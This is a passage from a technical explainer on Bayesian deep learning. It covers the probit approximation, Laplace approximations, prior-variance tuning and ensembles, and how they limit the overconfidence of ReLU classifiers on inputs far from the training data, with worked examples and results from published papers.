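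The probit formula is accurate at δ = 1 but less accurate in the limit, where it gives σ(1.596R) instead of Φ(R), where R is the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. The probit value is always lower, by at most about 0.018. This error matters more to a system with a strict threshold. When R = 3, the exact limit is 0.9987 and the probit limit is 0.9917, so the probit formula gives the other class about six times too much probability.

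All of this error comes from the third and last step of the derivation. After the second step, the formula is Φ(m/√(8/π + v)), which has the exact limit. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) notes that the third step is optional, since computers can evaluate Φ easily, but that it improves the approximation in practice. In the running example, it does so at δ = 1, where stopping after the second step gives 0.856, which is less accurate than the probit formula's 0.845. At δ = 10, stopping after the second step gives 0.976, almost the exact value.

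Using a different constant changes the limit slightly. Daunizeau matched the variances of the logistic and Gaussian distributions instead of the slopes at zero, which replaces π/8 ≈ 0.393 with 3/π² ≈ 0.304. Daunizeau then fitted the constant to simulations and obtained 0.368, which kept the relative error below 2% for means between −10 and 10 and variances up to 256. In the running example, the limit is 0.974 with 3/π² and 0.964 with the fitted constant.

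### Rising or falling towards the limit

In the table, the averaged classifier is more confident at δ = 10 than at δ = 1, although it is less confident than the MAP classifier at both points. In the outer region of a network without offsets, |z| has the form δA/√(1 + πδ²B/8) with A and B constant, so averaging caps confidence there but never makes it decrease as δ grows.

Confidence falls with distance only if something other than the growing part of the logit supports the prediction near the data. An offset can do this. Adding a known offset of 4 to the running example makes the mean logit 2δ + 4 and leaves the variance at δ². The probit confidence is then 0.994 at δ = 1 and 0.978 at δ = 10, and it falls towards the same limit of 0.960. A change of linear region between the data and the outer region can have the same effect. Kristiadi and colleagues plotted a toy dataset where confidence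 was high at the data points and settled at a constant as they scaled the points up.

How soon confidence settles depends on the standard deviation of the slope, not on the ratio that sets the limit. z is within 5% of its limit once the logit's standard deviation reaches about 5, which happens at δ = 5 in the running example. If the slope had mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.01, the limit would be the same, but δ would have to reach about 500.

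### The two theorems

The limits so far apply to one ray at a time. For two-class networks, Kristiadi and colleagues proved two upper bounds that don't depend on the exact direction. Both apply to the probit confidence σ(|z|), not the exact average.

Their Theorem 2.4 covers a Gaussian over the last layer only. For any input x,

lim σ(|z(δx)|) ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min(Σ)/8) ) as δ → ∞.

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the weights in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest.

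The proof starts from the limit of |z|, which is |μ·r| / √(π rᵀΣr/8). The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖r‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The variance rᵀΣr is at least λ_min(Σ)‖r‖², because λ_min(Σ) is the smallest variance along any unit vector. Substituting these two bounds cancels ‖r‖ and gives an upper bound that does not depend on the direction of the ray.

Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian over all the weights, after linearisation. For a network with at least as many weights as input features,

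lim σ(|z(δx)|) ≤ σ( ‖u‖ / ( s_min(J) √(π λ_min(Σ)/8) ) ) as δ → ∞.

The vector u is the slope of the logit in the outer region, as before, with one entry for each input feature. The matrix J contains the derivatives of those entries with respect to the weights, evaluated at the mean. Its smallest singular value, s_min(J), is the smallest factor by which Jᵀ can stretch an input vector. The growing part of the gradient d is δJᵀx, so the variance grows at least as fast as δ² λ_min(Σ) s_min(J)² ‖x‖². Both u and J depend on the outer region, so different directions can have different bounds.

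In the second part of each theorem, which covers networks without offsets, σ(|z|) never exceeds its limit once δ is large enough. This is because |z| never decreases in the outer region.

### Loose and empty bounds

The last-layer bound equals the true limit only in the worst case, when the growing features point along the mean weight vector and the Gaussian is narrowest in that direction. Otherwise the bound is higher than the true limit, sometimes too high to be useful.

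For example, suppose a last layer has two independent weights. The first has mean 2 and variance 1. The second has mean 0 and a variance of only 0.01, because the data determine it more precisely. Along a ray on which only the first feature grows, at rate 1, the probit limit is 0.960, as in the running example. The bound, however, uses the second weight's variance. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ_min(Σ) = 0.01, it is σ(31.9), which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴.

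The looseness is hard to avoid because the two inequalities in the proof hold for the feature vector of any input, so the bound also applies to the probit confidence at every training example. If the averaged classifier assigns probability 0.99 to the right class for even one training example, the bound is at least 0.99. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee low confidence far from the data for a classifier that is usefully confident near it.

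The bound gets weaker with more training data. In a Laplace approximation, Σ is the inverse of I/τ² + H, where τ² is the prior variance and H is the curvature of the summed training loss. Each eigenvalue of Σ is therefore 1/(1/τ² + λ), where λ is the matching eigenvalue of H. H is a sum over training examples, so its eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. If τ² = 1 and the largest eigenvalue of H rises from 99 to 990, λ_min(Σ) falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the number inside the sigmoid in the example rises from 32 to about 100.

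The true limit can also rise with more data. Roughly four times as much data would halve the standard deviation of a well-determined slope. In the running example, this would raise the probit limit from 0.960 to 0.998 and the exact limit from 0.977 to 0.99997, even if none of the new data lay farther out. This happens because the posterior represents uncertainty about which straight line to extend, but hardly any about whether the line should stay straight.

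Directions that the data don't constrain can lower the confidence limit. Suppose a last-layer hidden unit is off for every training input. The training loss then doesn't depend on its outgoing weight, so weight decay brings that weight's mean to zero and its variance stays at τ². If the unit turns on along some ray, it adds variance to the slope without changing its mean. One such unit with growth rate 1 and a prior variance of 15 would raise the slope's standard deviation in the running example from 1 to 4 and lower the exact limit from 0.977 to 0.691.

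Both bounds are uninformative if the covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue. In Theorem 2.3, this happens when some weights are held fixed, even if the remaining weights give the slope plenty of variance. In a flat outer region, u and J are both zero, so the bound is undefined, although the confidence stays below one.

### Why the decision boundary stays where it is

In the probit formula, the number under the square root is always at least 1, so dividing by the root can shrink m but can't change its sign, and z is zero exactly where m is zero. The averaged probability is therefore 0.5 exactly where the network with mean weights gives 0.5, which Kristiadi and colleagues state as a separate proposition. If the mean is the MAP estimate, the averaged classifier assigns every input to the same class as the MAP network, so its accuracy is the same.

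Averaging the sigmoid exactly over a Gaussian logit also preserves the decision boundary. The Gaussian is symmetric about its mean m and the sigmoid is symmetric about the point (0, 0.5), so the average probability is above 0.5 when m is positive and below it when m is negative. This can fail when the logit isn't Gaussian. If we draw weights for all layers and run the full network on each draw, the distribution of logits may be skewed, and the average probability can cross 0.5 where m isn't zero. Kristiadi and colleagues mention Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, as a method that doesn't preserve the boundary.

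The predicted classes stay the same, but the order of the confidences can change. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) describes this kind of correction as a temperature that adapts to each input. Two inputs with a MAP logit of 2 both have a MAP confidence of 0.881. If one has a logit variance of 1 and the other 16, the probit formula lowers their confidences to 0.845 and 0.677.

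### Several classes

The 2020 proof by Kristiadi and colleagues covers only two classes. They write that extending it to more classes is not straightforward, even with the analytic approximations then available, and they study the multi-class case experimentally.

The argument for the exact limit does carry over. For almost every weight vector, as δ grows, the softmax at δx tends to 1 for the class whose logit has the largest slope and to 0 for the others. Averaged over weight vectors, the probability of each class therefore tends to the posterior probability that its slope is the largest. If at least two classes have a nonzero chance of this, the limiting confidence is below 1. Lu and colleagues describe an equivalent effect in ensembles, where each network makes a hard decision as the softmax temperature goes to zero, and the average approaches a majority vote. In a network without offsets,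 multiplying the input by δ is the same as dividing the temperature by δ.

Suppose there are three classes whose slopes are independent Gaussians with means 2, 0 and 0 and variance 1/2 each. The difference between any two slopes then has variance 1, as in the running example. The first class has the largest slope with probability 0.959, slightly below the two-class value of 0.977, because its slope must exceed two others instead of one.

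There is no good closed formula for the predictive probabilities with several classes. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020) called this an open problem. The common choice is a generalised probit formula, which divides each mean logit mₖ by √(1 + πvₖ/8) and then applies the softmax, where vₖ is that logit's own variance. It gives a finite limit along δx for the same reason as before, but the limit can be far from the right one.

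One reason is that the formula ignores correlations between logits, as *Laplace Redux* (2021) points out. Suppose two slopes have means 2 and 0, a variance of 16 each and a covariance of 15.5. Because they are strongly correlated, their difference has a variance of only 1. The exact limit is therefore 0.977, whereas the generalised formula gives 0.690.

The separate divisors also mean that adding the same number to every logit can change the probabilities, which doesn't happen in an ordinary softmax. Take two logits with means 1 and 0 and variances 16 and 0. The generalised formula gives the first class a probability of 0.59, which is about right. If we add 2 to both logits, the true probability stays the same, but the formula now gives 0.29. The predicted class changes, so this version does not guarantee that the decision boundary is preserved. A sentence in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation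 for Large Language Models* (2023) seems to be missing a "not", and as printed it reads as if the two-class guarantee extended to the softmax.

Lu and colleagues avoid both problems by working with differences between logits. The most complete of their three versions is

pₖ ≈ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(mₖ − mᵢ)/√(1 + πvₖᵢ/8))),

where the sum runs over the other classes i and vₖᵢ is the variance of the difference between logits k and i. They then rescale the results to add up to one. This version needs the covariance of every pair of logits, so its cost grows with the square of the number of classes. It reduces to the ordinary probit formula for two classes, but it isn't exact for more. In the three-class example it gives a limit of 0.924 and the generalised probit formula gives 0.979, on either side of the true 0.959.

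The method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, the Laplace bridge, behaves quite differently far from the data. It converts the Gaussian over the logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, with parameters

αₖ = (1/vₖ)(1 − 2/K + (exp(mₖ)/K²) Σ exp(−mₗ)),

where the sum runs over all K classes. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters. Along δx, every variance grows like δ², so this growth cancels in the division, but the exponentials of the means remain. The largest probability therefore tends to one, however wide the Gaussian is. With two classes and equal variances, the formula reduces to the softmax of the mean logits, which is the MAP prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues use a version that first divides the means by a multiple of the square root of the summed variances, and this makes the limit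 finite again.

Mucsányi and colleagues replace the softmax with a sigmoid for each class, divided by the sum of the sigmoids. They average each sigmoid with the probit formula and prove a bound on the resulting error. The part of the error that comes from the probit formula does not increase with the number of classes. The theorem assumes that the means and variances of the logits stay within a fixed, bounded range, which they found to be approximately true for two kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Along δx, however, both grow without limit, so the guarantee does not cover distant inputs.

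Confidence also stays above the uniform value of 1/K in real multi-class networks. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* reports confidence on 1,000 scaled test images from each of four datasets, using a Gaussian over the last layer only. Even at large scale factors, confidence did not fall to 1/K on any dataset. It came close on some, but on MNIST it stayed far above the uniform value of 0.1.

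## Laplace approximations: construction, cost and measured effect

The limits derived so far assume a Gaussian over the weights. A Laplace approximation builds one around a trained network. It uses the MAP estimate as the mean, so it only requires computing a covariance matrix and leaves the trained weights unchanged. The reduction in confidence depends mainly on which parts of the covariance one keeps and how wide one makes the prior.

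### From a trained network to a Gaussian

The training loss L(θ), summed cross-entropy plus weight decay, is the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Its gradient is zero at the minimum, so close to θ_MAP

L(θ) ≈ L(θ_MAP) + ½ (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ_MAP),

where Λ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The exponential of −L(θ) is then proportional to a Gaussian density with mean θ_MAP and covariance Σ = Λ⁻¹. As before, Λ = H + I/σ₀², where H is the Hessian of the summed cross-entropy alone and σ₀² is the prior variance, earlier written τ².

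The whole procedure is short:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, or download a trained one.
2. Pass the training data through it once more and add up the Hessian.
3. Add 1/σ₀² to the diagonal and invert the result.
4. For each new input, average the class probabilities over the Gaussian.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, its logit is wx, and every training input x is 1 or −1. Each example then adds p(1 − p) to the Hessian H, where p is the probability the network gives to class 1. With 100 examples at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, H is 9. A prior variance of 1 adds 1 to this, and the variance of w is the inverse of the sum, 1/10. If p were 0.999 or 0.001, H would be only 0.1 and the variance 0.91. The loss is almost flat once a network fits its labels with near-certainty, so the approximation gives the weight a much larger variance.

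Computing the exact Hessian of a deep network takes a lot of computation. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse may not be a valid covariance. Most methods therefore use the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. For one training example, the Hessian of the cross-entropy is JᵀBJ plus a second term. J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and B contains the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. The second term contains the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps JᵀBJ, which never has negative eigenvalues, and drops the second term.

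Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, point out that the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops from the Hessian is zero if the network predicts every training label perfectly or if its logits are linear in its weights. The first condition is unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting. They conclude that using the Gauss-Newton matrix in effect replaces the network with its linearisation at the MAP estimate. This changes nothing for the last layer alone, where the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian because the logits are already linear in that layer's weights.

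### What each covariance stores

The full covariance matrix of a network's P weights has P² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to P³. A single hidden layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs already makes this impractical.

| Version | Numbers stored for a 512 × 512 hidden layer | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69 billion | Nothing |
| Kronecker-factored | 524,288 | Correlations between layers, and some structure within each layer |
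| Diagonal | 262,144 | All correlations between weights |
| Last-layer | None | All uncertainty about the hidden layers |

The diagonal version takes little computation, but it can overstate the variance on familiar inputs and understate it on unfamiliar ones. Suppose two last-layer weights have the same feature value on every training input, so the data determine only their sum. Let each entry of H be 99 and the prior variance 1. The full Laplace approximation gives the sum a variance of 0.01 and the difference a variance of 2. The diagonal version gives both a variance of 0.02. It therefore doubles the variance on familiar inputs, where the two features are equal, and divides it by 100 on unfamiliar inputs where they are equal and opposite.

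For each layer, the Kronecker-factored version stores one matrix for the correlations among the layer's inputs and another for the correlations among the loss gradients at its outputs. It approximates the Hessian entry for two weights in the layer as the product of the matching entries of these matrices. This would be exact if the inputs and gradients were independent, which they generally aren't. Inverting the two small matrices separately avoids having to invert a large one.

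The prior adds 1/σ₀² to the diagonal, and the result no longer has the product form. A common shortcut, called damping, adds 1/σ₀ to the diagonal of each factor instead. If the factors have eigenvalues of 3 and 3 and the prior variance is 1, the correct eigenvalue is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but damping gives (3 + 1)(3 + 1) = 16, so the variance is 0.0625 instead of 0.1. Immer and colleagues warn that damping can distort a posterior in this way, and they combine the prior with the factors exactly. Kristiadi and colleagues use damped factors, and the smaller variance raises the asymptotic confidence they set out to reduce.

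The last-layer version treats the hidden layers as fixed. A large image network such as ResNet-152 ends in 2,048 features, so with two classes the method has to invert a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix only once. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the last layer has about two million weights, and its full covariance would have 4.2 trillion entries. Kronecker factors for the same layer have 5.2 million entries in total. Networks sampled from the Gaussian approximation to the posterior all compute the same features, so their predictions far from the data can differ only because their last-layer weights differ.

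In a small test, *Laplace Redux* compares the first three versions on a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The AUROC for distinguishing these images from handwritten characters was 0.832 for the diagonal version, 0.836 for the Kronecker version and 0.876 for the full version. Prediction took about 30 seconds for the diagonal and Kronecker versions and 63 seconds for the full one. In a wider comparison on image benchmarks, the paper found the diagonal version significantly worse than the Kronecker version and advises against it. It also found that a Laplace approximation added after training usually works better on the last layer alone than on all the weights, because the all-layer version tends to fit the data less well.

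### Linearised predictions and sampled weights

Given a Gaussian over all the weights, one can predict by drawing weight vectors and running the real network with each, or by using the linearised predictive, which relies on the network's first-order expansion around the MAP estimate. Immer and colleagues show that sampling can fail badly, even though it seems more faithful because it uses the real network.

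They illustrate the reason with a classifier that has one input and the logit 5 tanh(wx + b). The training data have class 0 on the left and class 1 on the right, so the slope w should be positive. The true posterior is skewed and contains only positive slopes, but the Laplace approximation is symmetric about its mean, so it extends to negative ones. A network drawn with a negative slope predicts the classes in reverse order, and averaging in such networks pulls predictions towards 0.5 even where the data are clear. The linearised network extrapolates linearly in the parameters from the MAP estimate, so the same draws distort its predictions much less.

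On CIFAR-10 images, the MAP network had an accuracy of 80.92%. With the same Kronecker-factored Gaussian over the weights, sampling gave 21.74% and the linearised predictive gave 81.37%. Sampling from a damped version of the Gaussian gave 80.78%, so shrinking the covariance also prevents the large drop in accuracy. For separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the AUROC was 0.792 for the MAP network, 0.689 for sampling, 0.783 for damped sampling and 0.843 for the linearised predictive. However, on CIFAR-10 the linearised predictive had a higher calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than the MAP network, at 0.084 compared with 0.066.

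Linearising takes more computation per input because it requires the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. In the last-layer version, those derivatives are the features, which the network already computes.

The all-layer theorem in Kristiadi and colleagues' 2020 paper assumes the linearised predictive, but their multi-class experiments used diagonal and Kronecker Laplace approximations with 20 sampled networks. Those results show what sampling does far from the data, and they don't test the theorem's prediction rule.

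### The prior variance

Weight decay during training already implies a prior variance, but most users choose σ₀² separately afterwards. Kristiadi and colleagues describe its effect for two classes in Proposition 2.5. Raising σ₀² widens the Gaussian in every direction, so the variance of every logit grows or stays the same, and the probit confidence never rises. As σ₀² goes to zero, the confidence approaches that of the MAP network.

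As σ₀² goes to infinity, each eigenvalue of the covariance tends to 1/λ, where λ is the matching eigenvalue of H. This gives an upper bound on the confidence at x,

σ( |f(x)| / √(1 + π‖d‖²/(8 λ_max(H))) ),

where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights and λ_max(H) is the largest eigenvalue of H. The paper prints the bound with λ_max(H) as a multiplier, which can't be right: a sharply curved loss pins the weights down and should leave the confidence higher. The steps of the proof lead to the version with division.

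The proposition holds at every input, so a wide prior lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. How much confidence falls at a given input depends on which weights the data have determined. For example, a last layer might have two weights. The data determine the first well, with a mean of 2 and a curvature of 4. The second weight multiplies a feature that is zero on all the training inputs, so its mean and curvature are both 0. A familiar input has feature values of 2 and 0, which gives a MAP logit of 4. For the distant inputs, the table gives the exact limit.

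| Prior variance | Familiar input | Distant, only the first feature grows | Distant, both features grow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero (MAP) | 0.982 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.999996 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.99997 | 0.579 |
| Infinite | 0.967 | 0.99997 | 0.5 |

A wide prior greatly lowers confidence in the last column and barely lowers it on the familiar input. It also has little effect in the third column. There, the data keep the variance of the first weight below 1/4 however wide the prior is, so no choice of σ₀² can produce low confidence along such a ray.

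The small drop in confidence in the second column is also a best case. A new input from the familiar source might activate the second feature slightly, at 0.3. With a prior variance of 100, the network's confidence on it would then be 0.858 instead of 0.967.

### Tuning with noise images

Kristiadi and colleagues reject the simplest ways to choose σ₀². Making it as large as possible would leave the classifier underconfident on ordinary test data. Maximising the likelihood of held-out labels takes only familiar inputs into account, so it gives no reason to prefer caution elsewhere. They instead choose the σ₀² that minimises

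(average cross-entropy on held-out images) − 0.25 × (average entropy on noise images).

The noise images have independent, uniformly random pixel values. The entropy term rewards a σ₀² that spreads the predicted probability for these images evenly over the classes.

The entropy term's weight of 0.25 determines how much confidence on familiar data the method will give up. With ten classes, the entropy can rise by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which improves the objective by 0.58. That would offset lowering the probability of the correct label from 1 to 0.56 on every held-out image. With two classes, the largest possible improvement is 0.17, which would offset a fall from 1 to 0.84.

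One reported result is hard to reconcile with that ceiling. On a two-class version of MNIST, the tuned classifier had a mean confidence of 0.794 on test digits, which implies a cross-entropy of at least 0.23. A σ₀² near zero would have scored better unless the MAP network's cross-entropy was above about 0.06. The paper mentions an alternative to the entropy term, the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform target. This alternative has no such ceiling, and its use might explain the result.

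The more serious dependence is that tuning and the main test of distant inputs both use uniform noise images, which the test multiplies by 100 or 2,000. The test therefore moves outwards in the same kind of direction used in tuning, so its low confidences show what a well-chosen σ₀² can do more than they predict the confidence in an arbitrary direction. Kristiadi and colleagues avoided this dependence in another test, which scaled up ordinary test images from the two-class tasks, and the confidence again settled at a constant near one half.

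They also tried a much cruder Gaussian that gave every last-layer weight the same variance and ignored the Hessian. On toy data, it also kept confidence below one far from the training data, but its predictions near that data lost their structure. Enough variance limits confidence, and using the Hessian keeps that variance low near the training data.

### Results on two-class tasks

Kristiadi and colleagues built each two-class task from the two classes in a dataset that a network confused most often. They used LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The distant inputs were 2,000 noise images multiplied by 100. The table gives the MMC on familiar test images and on the scaled noise, with all figures averaged over ten trials.

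| Two classes from | MAP: familiar | MAP: noise | Last-layer Laplace: familiar | Last-layer Laplace: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.764 | 0.506 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.535 |

On CIFAR-10, the Laplace approximation reduced confidence on noise from 0.989 to just above 0.5 and raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. The MAP network was usually more confident on noise than on photographs, and with the Laplace approximation this almost never happened. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.113, because with two classes it cannot change how inputs rank by confidence.

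The drawback is that confidence also drops in the familiar column, by about 20 points or more. Accuracy is unchanged because averaging doesn't move the decision boundary here. LeNet classifies nearly all MNIST digits correctly, so a mean confidence of 0.794 is far too low. A system that accepted only predictions with confidence above 0.95 would reject many digits that the MAP network handled correctly.

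### Results with ten and a hundred classes

The multi-class tests used all the classes and noise scaled by a factor of 2,000. Each cell gives the MMC on familiar test images, then on the scaled noise.

| Training set | MAP | Last-layer | Diagonal | Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.992 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.999 | 0.845 / 0.849 | 0.929 / 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 / 0.987 | 0.928 / 0.174 | 0.884 / 0.607 | 0.865 / 0.618 |
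| SVHN | 0.985 / 0.987 | 0.932 / 0.275 | 0.888 / 0.608 | 0.908 / 0.624 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 / 0.995 | 0.746 / 0.059 | 0.764 / 0.415 | 0.734 / 0.371 |

The last-layer version, which needs the least computation, did best by a wide margin on three of the four datasets. Its confidence of 0.174 on CIFAR-10 is about as low as the experiment could have shown. The multi-class predictions average 100 random draws, and far from the data each draw is almost certain of one class, so the average for each class is close to the share of draws that favor it. If all ten classes were equally likely to be favored in each draw, the leading class would get about 15 of the 100 draws by chance. The true averaged confidence may therefore be closer to the uniform 0.1 than the reported 0.174 suggests.

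The networks again became somewhat less confident on familiar images, though the drop was smaller than in the two-class tasks. On CIFAR-10, this partly corrected the MAP network's overconfidence on its own test set. Last-layer Laplace reduced the calibration error from 13.1% to 3.6%, the same as temperature scaling. On MNIST, the diagonal version raised the error from the MAP network's 6.7% to 15.5%.

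The effect was smaller on unscaled images from other datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, last-layer Laplace lowered the MMC from 0.625 to 0.459, but the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. Most of the change was a general drop in confidence, with little improvement in distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images.

In an experiment with adversarial noise, the variance added by last-layer Laplace lowered confidence on enormous inputs but left it high on meaningless inputs of ordinary size. Kristiadi and colleagues took noise images and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, within the valid range, to maximise the MAP network's confidence. On these images, the CIFAR-10 network had an MMC of 0.997 with last-layer Laplace and above 0.99 with the diagonal and Kronecker versions. When they first multiplied the noise by 2,000 and then altered it in the same way, the MMC with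 last-layer Laplace was 0.174.

### The MNIST failure

With last-layer Laplace, the ten-class MNIST network still had a confidence of 0.999 on scaled noise. The AUROC was 0.096, so the network was usually more confident on noise than on real digits. The diagonal version raised the AUROC to 0.537. Only the Kronecker version worked well, with a confidence of 0.556 and an AUROC of 0.973.

Kristiadi and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant inputs, and the paper's title says that being Bayesian "even just a bit" fixes overconfidence. The theorem is weaker than these claims, because it covers only two classes and a limit of 0.999 would satisfy it, which is useless to anyone who relies on the classifier.

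According to an appendix, the last-layer version is less effective on MNIST, possibly because the eigenvalues of the covariance are too small. The architecture or the training procedure may be the cause. Small eigenvalues would fit the two-weight example, where confidence stays near certainty on a ray along a well-determined feature, whatever the prior. They would also fit the familiar column, where confidence moved only from 0.992 to 0.984, which suggests that the tuned Gaussian was narrow. The digits themselves aren't the problem, since the two-class MNIST network reached 0.675 with the same last-layer method.

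The effect of a Laplace approximation also depends on how the network was trained. Kristiadi and colleagues added Laplace approximations to MNIST networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to have low confidence on a collection of unrelated images. Last-layer Laplace lowered the confidence on scaled noise from 0.999 to 0.660, and the Kronecker version lowered it to 0.498. With ACET, which trains for low confidence in a neighbourhood of noise images, the confidence stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 under every version.

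The tuning probably helps explain the ACET result. That network already had a confidence of about 0.1 on noise within the pixel range, so the entropy term could not improve further and the objective did little to favor a wide Gaussian. The confidence on familiar digits did not change at all, which suggests that the tuning selected a very narrow one. But this can't be the full explanation, because the ACET network for CIFAR-100 was also close to uniform on noise, and last-layer Laplace still reduced its confidence on scaled noise from 0.993 to 0.054.

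### Time to build and to predict

Kristiadi and colleagues timed each version on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. These are the times in seconds for CIFAR-10, excluding the original training.

| Version | Building the Gaussian | Predicting on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | – | 1.2 |
| Last-layer | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| Diagonal | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| Kronecker | 78.1 | 151.0 |

Each version builds its Gaussian once, which takes little time. They differ in how long prediction takes. The last-layer version runs the hidden layers once and randomises only the final step, which adds half a second. The other two draw a complete set of weights 20 times and run the whole network with each. Last-layer Laplace clearly failed only on ten-class MNIST, where the Kronecker version is a practical alternative. It took 21.5 seconds there, compared with 0.9 for the last-layer version.

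### Software and later versions

*Laplace Redux* introduced laplace-torch, a PyTorch library that adds a Laplace approximation to a trained network in a few lines of code. By default, the library applies the approximation only to the last layer, using a Kronecker-factored Hessian, and predicts with the generalised probit formula. The formula needs no sampling, so prediction takes about as long as with the MAP network, but it can be quite inaccurate far from the data.

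The library's default way of choosing σ₀² is also different from the 2020 paper's. It maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate of its logarithm,

−L(θ_MAP) + (P/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ,

where L here includes the constants of the prior density, which depend on σ₀². This needs no validation set and no noise images. It also takes no account of inputs outside the training data, so nothing in it favours caution far away.

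With these defaults, the average confidence on OOD images fell from 0.750 to 0.675 for an MNIST network and from 0.761 to 0.690 for a CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC barely changed, going from 0.965 to 0.962 for MNIST and from 0.921 to 0.922 for CIFAR-10. A second configuration, which replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with the empirical Fisher matrix, lowered the confidence further, to 0.561 and 0.557, again with almost no change in AUROC. The empirical Fisher is built from the loss gradients at the true training labels. In the one-weight example, a training point whose correct label gets probability 0.99 adds 0.0099 to the Gauss-Newton matrix but only 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher. A well-fitted network therefore gets a much wider Gaussian, which is probably why its confidence falls further.

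*Laplace Redux* also tested realistic changes in data source, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and online comments about different demographic groups. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't lower the asymptotic confidence, so matching it on these tests is no evidence of how last-layer Laplace behaves on inputs far from the training data.

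Two of those tests used DistilBERT, a small language model, as a text classifier. For larger models, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* applies the Laplace approximation to a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the original network. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The scaling argument has no direct counterpart here, because a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary can't be multiplied by a constant.

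*laplax* (2025) is a more recent library for JAX, aimed at researchers who want to try new variants. Its paper cites the 2020 result on overconfidence as one reason to use Bayesian methods, but does not provide a new test of that result.

Other recent work changes the covariance to avoid the trade-off that σ₀² imposes. One design gives the weights a variance of one in every direction that leaves the linearised network's outputs on the training data unchanged, and zero in all other directions. Fast numerical methods can sample from this Gaussian, or compute the predictive variance at an input, without storing the full covariance matrix. The published evidence for this design covers calibration and OOD detection in large networks.

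This design can still let the confidence go to one along some rays δx. In the two-weight example, it would set the variance of the first weight to zero and that of the second to one. Familiar inputs would then keep their MAP confidence exactly, and the confidence would level off at Φ(2) = 0.977 along a ray where both features grow equally. But along a ray where only the first feature grows, the logit would have no variance, so the confidence would go to one, as it does for the MAP network.

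## Ensembles, dropout, variational inference and Monte Carlo sampling

Deep ensembles, dropout, variational inference and Monte Carlo sampling all predict by averaging over several sets of weights. Each set defines an ordinary ReLU network, so far from the data it assigns almost all probability to one class. The averaged probability of a class then tends to the share of networks that predict it. If 17 of 20 networks predict class 1 far along some ray, the confidence there tends to 0.85.

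### Counting votes

In the running example, the slope of the logit is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so each sampled network has a positive slope with probability 0.977. Five sampled networks all have slopes of the same sign with probability 0.977⁵ + 0.023⁵, or about 89%. When they do, their averaged confidence tends to 1, as it would for a single network, although the limit for the whole distribution is 0.977. The last column uses the wider distribution, with standard deviation 4.

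| Networks | Chance that all agree, sd 1 | Chance that all agree, sd 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 16% |
| 20 | 63% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 10% | practically zero |

With the narrower distribution, it would take 131 networks for a 95% chance that at least one disagrees with the majority. A small number of networks also restricts the confidence to a few values. Five networks and two classes allow only 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the limit. With ten classes, five networks can't bring the confidence below 0.2, which is twice the uniform value. The probit formula avoids this problem because it averages over the whole Gaussian.

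Averaging more networks brings the result closer to the mean over the distribution they are drawn from, but that distribution may be wrong. A scheme that gives almost every network a slope of the same sign will produce near-certain predictions whether it uses 20 networks or 2,000. How each scheme makes its networks differ therefore matters most.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. With M networks, training and prediction both take M times as long. However, the networks can end up in quite different parts of weight space, whereas a single Gaussian covers the area around one solution.

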